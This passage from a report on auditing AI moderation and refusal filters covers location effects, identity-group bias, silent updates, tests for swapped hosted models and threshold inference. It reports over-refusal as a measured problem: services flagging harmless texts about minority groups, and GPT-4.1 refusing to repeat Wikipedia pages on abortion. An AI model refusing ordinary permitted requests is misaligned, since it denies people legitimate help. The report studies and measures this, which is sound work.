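Russia had the highest overall moderation rate of the 12 locations, 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. But only three of the eight models tested through APIs were available there: DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2. Only DeepSeek was available in Cuba and Iran. Claude restricted the most answers of any model in the study, 38.4%, and GPT-4.1, which was unavailable in Russia, restricted the fewest, 20.6%. Russia's average could therefore be higher even if each model restricted the same share of answers in every location. A fair comparison between two locations would use only the models available in both.

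The paper also reports results for individual models, which avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted more than 50% of its answers to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, compared with about 35% for Germany and about 29% for Brazil. The reported p-value for the difference between India and Brazil is below 0.0001.

That p-value probably overstates the evidence. Each rate comes from about 20 statements in many languages, and translations of one statement are not independent tests. The researchers drew about half of the statements at random, so the sets may not have matched exactly. They also sent each query only once, and they presented this case as one of the most extreme among many combinations of model, subject and country. Sending the same statements repeatedly from India and Brazil, in alternating order, would be a better test.

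A VPN adds uncertainty because many strangers can share one of its addresses, and a provider might treat that address as risky based on what others have done with it. Lipphardt and colleagues used one VPN service for nine countries, including India, Germany and Brazil, and two others for China, Cuba and Iran. They checked that the addresses were in the right countries, but the addresses themselves could still have affected the results. Using several addresses in each country would show how much results vary within it. Even then, changing the address doesn't change where an account is registered, so the results may not match what residents experience.

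### Identity groups

Auditors can also test whether a filter treats text about some groups more harshly. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries in 2024 to five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

The team used texts that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless to compare each service's errors across eight groups. The most striking result was for Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people in one collection. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. Across the whole collection, it wrongly flagged 39% of harmless texts, compared with 6% for OpenAI's endpoint.

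These error rates measure how a service handles the texts in a collection, but texts about different groups also differ in other ways. One group's texts may contain more borderline cases or labelling mistakes. The researchers therefore also ran a paired test, replacing a word for a minority group with a word for the corresponding majority group and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The test used about 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,000 pairs based on real posts.

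Most minority terms received higher hate scores than their majority counterparts. The gap was largest for LGBTQ terms, and sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". The filter's threshold determines how many extra blocks these differences cause.

Swapping words also has limits because it assumes that both sentences are equally harmless. "I'm proud to be gay" and "I'm proud to be straight," for example, can carry different messages. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by using mostly short, explicit sentences.

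The two methods gave conflicting results on how Google's service treats Muslims. The service made many errors on harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the identity word made little difference to its output. Hartmann and colleagues find these results hard to reconcile and suggest that the service may react to related words such as "Islam".

Another audit suggests a possible explanation. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation systems, including Google's, on text about nine groups. On sentence templates filled with different identity words, Google's service gave Christian terms and terms for other religions the same typical score, about twice the overall median. If the service reacts to religion in general, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" will change little, even if it wrongly flags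 many texts about Muslims. This remains a hypothesis because the two audits may have used different categories of Google's scores.

Proebsting and colleagues measure unequal treatment by dividing a group's rate of wrongful flags by the rate for the whole dataset. These ratios can mislead without the underlying rates. The figures for OpenAI's endpoint show why:

| Texts | Overall wrongful flags | Group with the highest ratio | Ratio | Approximate rate for that group |
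|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV plots and other longer texts | 3% | Men | 5.05 | 15% |
| Online comments and other short texts | 20% | Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 44% |

The ratio for men is more than twice as high, but the endpoint wrongly flagged a much larger share of the short texts about non-Christian religions.

In the sentence templates, where only the identity word varied, OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged no sentences about men, so the word itself probably didn't cause the high rate for men in the longer texts. Those texts also differed in content, and stories associated with men may contain more violence. When the researchers read 50 of the longer texts that this endpoint had wrongly flagged, 29 involved violence. "Wrongly" here usually means that the film or programme had a rating suitable for teenagers, which is not necessarily the standard in OpenAI's policy.

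For LGBT terms, the endpoint's rate of wrongful flags in the templates was still 3.59 times the overall rate, so the words themselves seem to matter. The zeros for other groups are limited evidence of fairness because OpenAI had trained the endpoint on similar templates, and it may have learned to handle those sentences without becoming equally fair on ordinary text. Testing that would require new sentences that don't follow the same patterns.

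## Detecting changes over time

An audit describes a service on the dates of the tests, and the provider can change the service the next day. Some changes come with a new model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer requests by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. An auditor at least knows when a new model has come out and can repeat the tests.

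Providers also make changes without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the API name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months. A provider can also change its classifiers, hidden instructions or routing without changing the model. Of the nine providers in the study, eight publish release notes, but only two use them to flag safety-relevant changes. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven disclose which dated version of the model it uses. Outsiders therefore often have to infer changes from the system's answers.

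To claim that a filter has changed, an auditor has to send the same prompts with the same settings, use the same judge, and show that the distribution of outcomes differs, not just one outcome. An AI judge can also change between rounds. Auditors can guard against this by keeping the raw responses and having one judge score both rounds.

The prompts also have to match between rounds. In mid-August 2025, Dai and colleagues' AI Watchman system recorded DeepSeek refusing 2.5% of the English requests to repeat a Wikipedia page. At the end of the month it recorded 4.7%, but that round had collected only 1,480 of the usual 3,774 results. Only seven pages changed their result at any point in the English rounds, far too few to explain the rise, so most of it must come from which pages were missing.

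### Two alarms in 2025

Dai and colleagues highlight two changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the first, GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of the pages on the topic "Israel Global Image" on August 18, 2025, to refusing 60% on September 1.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many pages the topic had. The paper doesn't report the number, but it was at most ten. With ten pages, refusals rose from two to six. If GPT-4.1 still refused the first two, four pages changed from answered to refused, and a paired test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. With five pages, refusals rose from one to three, and the p-value is 0.5. Any page that changed from refused to answered would weaken the evidence further.

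The August round was also incomplete, with 2,650 of 3,774 results. It may have included only five Israel pages, one of them refused, while the September round had ten, six of them refused. The refusal rates would still be 20% and 60%, but the auditor could compare only five pages across the two rounds.

The result for a page can change even if the filter stays the same. When Dai and colleagues retested one page 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times. If a page always has a 75% chance of refusal and the auditor tests it once per round, a refusal followed by an answer has a probability of 0.75 × 0.25, and so does the reverse. The result will therefore change between consecutive rounds 37.5% of the time, on average.

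Some services are much noisier than others. Across the rounds, 173 of the 3,121 pages got inconsistent results from GPT-4.1, compared with 62 from GPT-5 and only three from DeepSeek in Chinese. Four new refusals on one topic would therefore be more surprising from DeepSeek than from GPT-4.1.

The second alarm concerned abortion. GPT-5 had refused none of the pages on this topic, but on September 2 it refused two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised the refusal rate from 0% to 20%. Two changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.5 in the paired test. This test does not account for how rarely GPT-5 refuses anything, but a rough calculation can.

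Between mid-August and September 2, GPT-5's refusals across the whole collection rose from 29 to 44. Suppose 30 of the 44 were new and fell at random among the 3,774 results. A given topic with ten pages would then have only about a 0.3% chance of gaining two or more refusals, so an auditor who had chosen abortion in advance would have good evidence of a change. But AI Watchman follows 421 topics, and on average about one of them would gain that many by chance. An auditor who searches all the topics for the biggest jump is therefore likely to find one that arose by chance.

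Further evidence makes the abortion case stronger than the Israel case. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose to 30%, and "History of abortion" was again among the refused pages. By then, abortion had already been singled out from the 421 candidate topics. GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, though it had not refused that page before. If the chance of refusal had been 75% all along, the probability of it answering three times in a row would have been only 1.6%.

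Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. That seems reasonable for GPT-4.1. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5, because they report the 100-run repeats only for GPT-4.1.

### Repetition, controls and many comparisons

Running every prompt several times in each round would make such alarms much easier to check. If a service refused a page in 5 of 20 runs in August and 15 of 20 in September, the p-value for that page would be about 0.004. With one run per round, the auditor would see at most one answer and one refusal. Repeats matter most at high temperatures. In Larsen's tests, a single run agreed with the repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.

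The repeats have to begin before the alarm. One hundred runs in September measure September's refusal rate precisely, but they can't recover August's.

Cost is the main obstacle. A full round of AI Watchman cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so running everything 100 times would cost at least $15,000 per round for GPT-5 alone. Repeating a small, fixed panel would be cheaper. Running ten pages 20 times each takes 200 requests, about a twentieth of a full round. But the auditor would have to choose the panel in advance and might choose the wrong topics.

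Control topics show whether a rise in refusals is specific to one topic. In the Israel case, refusal rates for related topics about other countries' images stayed fairly stable, and neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's moderation endpoint refused more of the Israel pages. This makes a general shift in GPT-4.1 or a fault in the test software less likely. It does little to rule out chance, because random variation can easily affect one topic on one model without affecting the others.

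An auditor who tests many topics also has to correct for the number of comparisons. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bonferroni correction when comparing many features of text, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, to detect a changed model. For 421 topics, this correction lowers the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 to about 0.00012.

AI Watchman's design cannot meet that standard for any single topic. Even if a service switched from answering all ten pages to refusing all ten, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The system can still flag topics for further testing. Later rounds provide fresh data on a flagged topic, and testing that topic alone doesn't require a correction for the other 420. Those rounds help distinguish lasting changes from chance jumps, which tend to fall back.

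### From a change to its cause

Showing that a service changed doesn't explain why. Different causes would tend to leave different patterns:

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| The provider updated the model | Answers on unrelated subjects change too, including their wording and length |
| The provider changed its policy | Prompts on related subjects change together and stay changed |
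| The provider is testing a change on some users | Some accounts get the new behaviour and others don't |
| Someone altered the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chat product gives its model | The chat product changes, but the same model does not change when it runs without those instructions |

The patterns overlap because a provider may, for example, carry out a policy change by retraining the model, or try it on some users first. Even an auditor who identifies the mechanism may not learn who decided on it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. External tests could have shown that Grok's answers had changed, but not whether xAI had approved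 the change.

Dai and colleagues suggest that political events may explain both of their cases. The rise in refusals about Israel coincided with news of ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, and they write that the timing "could suggest a policy response to external pressure". The rise in refusals about abortion came the week Texas lawmakers passed a bill allowing private individuals to sue distributors of abortion medication.

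Coincidences like this are easy to find. Most of AI Watchman's topics are publicly debated, so almost any two-week period will contain news about many of them. The dates are also imprecise, because AI Watchman labels each response with the day its batch finished, and a round takes about ten days. GPT-5's abortion refusals are dated September 2, the day before the Texas bill passed, so the bill's passage can't have caused them, although the debate beforehand could have.

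A political explanation does not fit the Israel result well, because the rise appeared in GPT-4.1 but not in the newer GPT-5. Dai and colleagues suggest OpenAI may have been testing policy changes on individual models. That is possible, but a random jump would also affect only one model.

A model's stated reason for a refusal is not reliable evidence of its cause, as GPT-4.1's complaints about length showed. The same caution applies to the abortion case, where the reasons in GPT-5's refusals included "potentially dangerous procedural details". That wording sounds more like a medical safety rule than a reaction to lawsuit risk.

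The researchers say they can only speculate about why OpenAI might have changed its policy, and that the patterns could be due to randomness or other system updates. They also say they lack the evidence to tie the changes to political pressure. An auditor could run a stronger test by naming the event in advance. For instance, the auditor could predict that refusals on abortion will rise the next time a state passes a similar bill, while refusals on other medical topics will not, and then check the prediction over several bills.

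### Tests for a swapped model

Researchers have developed more formal tests for a related problem. Many companies charge for access to open-weight models they host, and could save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. Since anyone can download the advertised model, an auditor can run a copy and compare its answers with the company's.

Even if the company is honest, its hosted model's answers won't match a local copy's word for word. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared hosted and local outputs from two models on 100 prompts, with random token sampling turned off, and found no exact matches. The auditor therefore has to compare distributions of outputs.

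One test collects many answers from two sources and measures how similar they are, token by token. If the sources differ, answers from the same source should resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. The test then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates this difference in similarity each time, to estimate how large it would be by chance alone.

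Cai and colleagues applied this test to a model and its quantized version, which stores its parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run. When a random 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which was the false-alarm rate the researchers had allowed for when nothing was swapped. Four-fifths of the answers still came from the original model, and the rest were only slightly different.

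*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets more information from each request. For every prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the company and many from the genuine copy, scores each by how predictable its words are to the genuine model, and ranks the company's answer among the others. If both sources run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so if the company's answers cluster at certain ranks, something differs. In the paper's experiments, this test detected substitutions better than the similarity test.

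Honest companies can also change a model's output by choosing different temperatures, adding default instructions or discouraging repetition. An auditor who compares a company's output with that of a single reference setup may accuse the company of swapping models when it has only chosen different settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem with a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The test then adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes much of the shift that a company's settings tend to cause across all its answers. Answers from another model should still stand out individually, so the test counts the very surprising ones that remain. It raises an alarm if there are more of them than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate setups.

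The paper evaluates the test on 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and type of request. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test raised an alarm in at least 69% of trials for 13 of the 16 combinations. The median was 99%. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% for 26 endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) that the paper treats as honest. When the researchers adjusted the similarity and rank tests to tolerate the same range of legitimate setups, those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions tried.

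API-TAIL still performed poorly in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. When the substitute handled 10% of requests, the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. At 25%, the test raised an alarm in only 7% of trials with 200 requests. All the mixtures were created for the study, so the results don't show how often companies swap models in practice.

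### A closed filter's own past

All three tests need a trusted copy of the model as a reference. Outsiders have no such copy of a provider's closed filter, so they can only compare the filter's current behavior with records of its past behavior. Someone must therefore have started recording before the change.

To detect changes in hosted models, Chauvin and colleagues send each one the letter "x" every hour, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each of the top candidates for that token. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers average 24 hourly readings and compare them with the next 24. They report a change only if the difference is large and far outside the endpoint's usual range.

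Over more than four months, researchers checked 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. They had asked some companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish an updated model from new hardware or software. It costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI companies, return them.

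Other methods need only the output text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where the model's likeliest next tokens are almost tied, so that even a small change to the model noticeably changes how often each one appears. The paper tests this method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint, so auditors don't have to search for ties.

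Auditors of safety filters could apply the idea of near-ties by monitoring prompts that the service refuses about half the time. Slightly tightening the filter might raise the refusal rate of such a prompt from 50% to 70% but barely affect a prompt that the service already refuses 99% of the time. Borderline prompts also produce the most false alarms when run only once, so auditors would need to repeat them many times in each round.

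The auditor should also keep comparing new results with the earliest ones. If a filter tightens a little every week, each round of results may look much like the one before, even though the first and last differ greatly.

Chauvin and colleagues' records are also relevant to the Israel case. They were recording GPT-4.1 in August 2025 and report no change on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed, which is some evidence against a major update to GPT-4.1 at that time. A small update could have gone unreported, because their rule for reporting a change is strict. They could also have missed a new filter outside the model, which could block pages about Israel without affecting the model's response to the letter "x".

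## Locating a filter's threshold

When a filter starts blocking more, the provider may have lowered its threshold or changed the classifier that scores the text. The filter blocks a text x when its score s(x) is greater than the threshold t. How much an auditor can learn about t depends on whether the service shows its scores, offers an adjustable setting, or reports only whether it blocked the text.

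### Visible scores

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for programmers, shows what the company's moderation endpoint returns for a frame from a war film. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frame scored 0.86 for violence, which the endpoint flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it didn't. The threshold for violence must therefore be below 0.86, and the one for graphic violence must be at least 0.38. This single example leaves a range so wide that both categories could share a threshold of 0.5.

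Testing more texts narrows the range in which the threshold can lie. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 paragraphs of war reporting, and the endpoint flags every paragraph that scores 0.48 or more for violence and none that scores 0.46 or less. The threshold then lies between those two scores. If the endpoint instead flagged a paragraph at 0.48 and passed another at 0.50, no single threshold on that score could produce both results. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) compared flags with scores on an early version of the endpoint and found a different threshold for each category.

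Auditors have to measure these thresholds because OpenAI's documentation doesn't list them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports performance scores for the classifier ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. But each score combines the results at every possible threshold, so the scores don't show which thresholds OpenAI chose.

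A measured threshold applies only to the version tested. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that customers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate. It also advises them to treat scores as signals for their own policies, so two services that use the endpoint may block at different scores.

According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the scores reflect the likelihood that a text matches the category. If so, about 40% of texts that score 0.4 should match it, but only in a mix of texts like the one OpenAI used for calibration. In a collection of recipes, probably far fewer than 40% of the texts that score 0.4 for violence would be violent.

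### A poor threshold or a poor classifier

Visible scores can also show whether a filter's errors come from its threshold or from the way it ranks texts. The standard measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Hartmann and colleagues report these results for two of the services they audited, on 7,800 mostly machine-written statements, half of them hateful:

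| Service | Accuracy | AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Perspective | 61.6% | 82.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Google's service | 62.7% | 65.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

The two services are about equally accurate, but for different reasons. Perspective ranks the texts fairly well but misses most of the hateful ones because its threshold is too high for this collection. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would raise Perspective's accuracy to about 75%. Under the same assumption, Google's service would reach about 61%, so moving its threshold would hardly help.

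The customer decides which score leads to a block, so a poor threshold isn't necessarily the provider's choice. Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the providers gave little guidance on how to choose a threshold.

### Twitch's strictness settings

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, which screens chat messages on the live-streaming site Twitch. AutoMod doesn't show scores, but streamers can set each of its filters to one of five levels.

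The researchers opened their own streams, where nobody else would see the messages, and ran three programs. One posted messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and the third collected AutoMod's notices of messages it had held back. They sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025, mostly from four research datasets of hateful and harmless text.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages and about 16% of the harmless ones. It flagged 41% of hateful messages in a collection designed to fool classifiers, 19% of real posts that every annotator had found offensive, and only 6% to 7% in two collections of implicit hate, which relies more on stereotypes and insinuation than on slurs.

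To see how much the setting mattered, the team ran one of the implicit collections at all five levels:

| Setting | Hateful messages flagged |
|---|---|
| No filter | 0.18% |
| Less | 5.31% |
| Some | 6.31% |
| More | 6.40% |
| Maximum | 6.42% |

Raising the filter from "Less" to "Maximum" catches only another 1.1% of the messages, so a streamer who turns it up will see little improvement on this kind of text. If the setting moves a threshold along a single score, almost 94% of these messages score too low for even "Maximum" to catch. An earlier screening step that the setting doesn't control seems to have caught the few messages blocked with the filter off.

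These figures alone don't prove that the classifier is poor, because it might rank the messages correctly while Twitch offers only high thresholds. Another of the team's experiments makes that explanation unlikely. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in harmless statements, such as educational or empowering ones. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited words in an empowering context, yet AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the statements at "Some" and 98.5% at "Maximum".

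At the same setting, AutoMod flagged nearly all of these harmless statements and missed nearly all of the implicit hate. No single threshold could fix both errors, so the problem on these texts is how the classifier ranks them.

AutoMod has separate filters for different kinds of discrimination, so it may have scored the two sets of texts on slightly different scales. The researchers also built the harmless statements around sensitive phrases, so the 98.5% doesn't show how often AutoMod blocks ordinary chat. Another test supports their view that AutoMod relies heavily on particular words. When they replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through, it flagged all 110.

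AutoMod was also consistent. It blocked 35 of the 100 hateful messages the researchers sent, and it blocked the same 35 when they mixed in harmless messages. Changing the order of messages never changed a verdict.

### What yes-or-no answers leave out

Most chatbots show neither scores nor settings, so an auditor cannot recover the threshold as a number. Suppose three texts score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter blocks the second and third. Squaring the scores and the threshold changes the scores to 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81 and the threshold to 0.25, but the filter still blocks the same two texts.

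The same is true of any rescaling g that preserves the order of the scores:

s(x) > t exactly when g(s(x)) > g(t)

Both versions of the filter make the same decision on every possible text, so an auditor could not determine whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.25, even with unlimited testing. If the filter is as consistent as AutoMod, its yes-or-no answers only sort texts into two groups, and an auditor can't use them to work out which of two blocked texts scored higher.

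Inconsistent filters reveal a little more. If a service refuses one prompt 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, the first probably has the higher score. To model this, add a random error e to the score on each run:

probability of refusal = probability that s(x) + e > t

If the errors follow the same distribution for every prompt, ranking prompts by their probability of refusal also ranks them by score. But the errors may vary more for some prompts than for others. With a threshold of 0.5 and normally distributed errors, a prompt whose score averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 is refused about 16% of the time. A prompt whose score averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05 is refused only about 2% of the time, even though its average is closer to the threshold. Repeated testing therefore ranks prompts by their probability of refusal, and this ranking may differ from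 the ranking by score.

An auditor can also locate a threshold relative to a set of prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, do this with signal detection theory. The method needs prompts that people have already labelled safe or unsafe. H is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe prompts that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

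- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well its refusals separate unsafe prompts from safe ones.
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] measures where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a service refuses 95% of unsafe prompts and 20% of safe ones before an update, and 80% and 5% afterwards. d′ is about 2.5 in both cases, while c rises from −0.4 to 0.4. The service has become more permissive without getting better or worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones.

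Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities. The average c was 0.30 when the instructions prioritised refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 when they prioritised answering, and c was higher under the second set for all 13 models. The instructions had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. A provider can therefore make a model stricter by editing its hidden instructions, without making it more accurate. The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models, which received 850 requests under each set of instructions, than for the three commercial ones, which received 28 to 30.

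The method avoids the rescaling problem by assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, which sets the scale. Its results also depend on the prompts. If an auditor replaced the unsafe prompts with more obvious ones, the model would refuse more of them and c would fall, even though the model hadn't changed.

### Four Wikipedia pages, 100 times each

Dai and colleagues measured refusal probabilities directly when they followed up their alarm about abortion in September 2025. They asked GPT-4.1 to repeat each of four Wikipedia pages 100 times:

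| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 runs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | 100 | 96% to 100% |
| "Abortion" | 88 | 80% to 93% |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | 75 | 66% to 83% |
| "Skilled worker" | 0 | 0% to 4% |

The gap between 88 and 75 has a p-value of about 0.03, so the order of the two middle pages is probably right.

The order also depends on what counts as a refusal. In the other 12 runs of "Abortion", GPT-4.1 did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the page. If those runs count as soft moderation, the page failed all 100 times and ties with "History of abortion".

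Dai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 is less consistent about text near the moderation system's decision boundary. On this reading, "History of abortion" is well inside the forbidden region, "Skilled worker" is well outside it, and "Anti-abortion movements" is near the boundary. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

Refusals may vary because of chance in how the model begins its answer, with no boundary involved. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calculates a model's probability of refusing by adding the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases. If those phrases have a combined probability of 75%, the model will refuse about 75 times in 100 without comparing any score with a threshold.

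A fixed threshold could also produce mixed results if it applies to something that varies between runs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the same prompt could lead to different reasoning and outcomes in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The outcomes varied much less once the researchers held the reasoning fixed. This explanation is unlikely for GPT-4.1, which doesn't write such reasoning. An output filter with a fixed threshold is also unlikely here, because every successful answer would contain almost the same text and should get the same verdict.

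Several filters in sequence could produce the same refusal rate as a single filter. If two filters each block a page half the time, independently of each other, the page gets through both 25% of the time. An auditor would see a 75% refusal rate and might conclude that the page is near one filter's threshold, when it is near the thresholds of both.

The provider might also divide requests among different versions of the model. If 75% of requests went to a version that always refuses the page and the rest to one that never does, the page would not be near either version's boundary. In the simplest form of this explanation, every page on which the versions disagree would have the same refusal rate. The rates of 88% and 75% are some evidence against this simple form, but versions that each respond inconsistently could produce them.

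Larsen also describes the prompts with unstable results as borderline cases. This is partly true by definition, because a prompt that a model refuses about half the time can't have stable results. To test whether results are unstable because prompts are near the threshold, an auditor needs a separate measure of how near they are. For instance, people could rate how sensitive each of 50 encyclopedia pages is before anyone tests them. If the explanation is right, pages with middling ratings should give the least consistent results. The auditor should also match the pages for length, which GPT-4.1 often gave as its reason for refusing.

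### Why text has no single dose

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations, has a standard method for finding a threshold when responses vary. To test hearing, a researcher plays tones at several volumes, many times each, and plots how often the listener hears them at each volume. The result is usually an S-shaped dose-response curve, with volume as the dose. Researchers often define the threshold as the volume at which the listener hears half the tones. If the curve is steep, responses change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" over a small range of volumes.

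The method works because the researcher can measure the volume independently of the response and change it without changing the pitch or duration. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports an experiment on open-weight models with a similarly controllable variable. The researchers added a pattern associated with refusal to a model's internal activity and increased its strength step by step. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts both rose, and the gap between them was largest at intermediate strengths. Refusal rates levelled off at much lower strengths for some patterns than for others. An outside auditor can't run this experiment on a closed service because it requires access to the model's internals.

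An auditor who can change only the prompt has no comparable dose. Consider three questions:

1. What is protein?
2. How does the body digest protein?
3. How do digestive enzymes recognise the proteins they break down?

Each question is more technical than the one before, but also longer and worded with rarer terms. If a chatbot refuses only the third, any of these differences could explain the refusal, as could the word "enzymes" alone. The form of a request can also matter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that refusals on an offensive-language task varied with how strictly the prompt required an answer, but this wording made little difference on a logical inference task.

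Expert ratings can provide a rough scale. The auditor could have biologists rate 100 harmless questions from 1 to 5 for technical detail, choose questions of similar length at each level, and run each one 20 times. That would show whether refusals become more common as questions get more technical. But a 50% refusal rate at level 3 could mean that the service refuses each question half the time, or that it always refuses half the questions and never refuses the others. The auditor would have to check the results for each question to distinguish the two.

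Even when auditors have a rating scale and can see the scores, there may be no clean threshold. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared the self-harm scores from OpenAI's endpoint with four levels of suicide risk: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. The researchers set thresholds of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 from the distribution of scores. The scores for ideation and behaviour overlapped, and the paper concludes that no fixed threshold on these scores cleanly separates adjacent levels. The overlap doesn't mean that the endpoint fails at its own task, because OpenAI's categories describe kinds of content, not clinical severity.

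### Wording a threshold claim

When a filter's scores are visible, an auditor can report its threshold as a range: "On 3 March, this version of the endpoint flagged every test text that scored 0.48 or more for violence and none that scored 0.46 or less." For an adjustable filter, the auditor should name the setting and the collection of texts, as in "At 'Maximum', AutoMod flagged 6.42% of the hateful messages in this collection."

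If a chatbot gives only answers or refusals, an auditor can report how often it refused a particular request, as in "In September 2025, GPT-4.1 explicitly refused to repeat 'Anti-abortion movements' through the API in 75 of 100 runs, and 'Skilled worker' in none." It would be wrong to call 75% GPT-4.1's threshold for abortion content, because it is the refusal rate for one page. An auditor who has tested many rated questions can also report where refusals increase, as in "Refusals rose from 5% at level 2 to 60% at level 4, as rated by three biologists." That locates the rise on the biologists' scale, whether or not the filter itself measures technical detail.

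## Inferring which component acted and by what rule

An auditor can know which requests a service refuses without knowing which mechanism refuses them. Two mechanisms are observationally equivalent if they return the same outputs on every test the auditor runs. In a hypothetical example, filter A blocks any request that contains the word "poison", and filter B is a trained classifier that estimates whether the user wants to hurt someone.

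| Request | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | Blocked | Blocked |
| Which poison would kill a person unnoticed? | Blocked | Blocked |
| How do I bake bread? | Allowed | Allowed |
| When did the Second World War end? | Allowed | Allowed |
| What is the number for poison control? | Blocked | Allowed |

The filters respond identically to the first four requests and differently to the fifth. If an unknown filter blocked the fifth request, that would rule out B but wouldn't prove the filter was A, because a badly trained classifier might also react to the word "poison" alone.

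Even after many tests, many different blocking rules can fit the results. Suppose a service accepted only 20 different requests and always treated each one the same way. There would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rules for which requests to block. Each test of a new request rules out half of the remaining rules, so 1,024 would still fit after 10 tests. Real services accept an almost unlimited number of texts, so far more rules would remain. To narrow them down further, an auditor has to assume that the rule has a simple form or find evidence beyond whether each request was blocked.

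Auditors may not be able to tell from a refusal's wording which layer produced it. "I can't help with that" could be the model's own trained refusal or a fixed message from an input classifier. Error codes are the best clues, followed by interrupted answers and comparisons with a copy of the model that runs without the provider's filters. Mismatches within an answer are weaker clues, and response times are weaker still.

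### Error codes and interrupted answers

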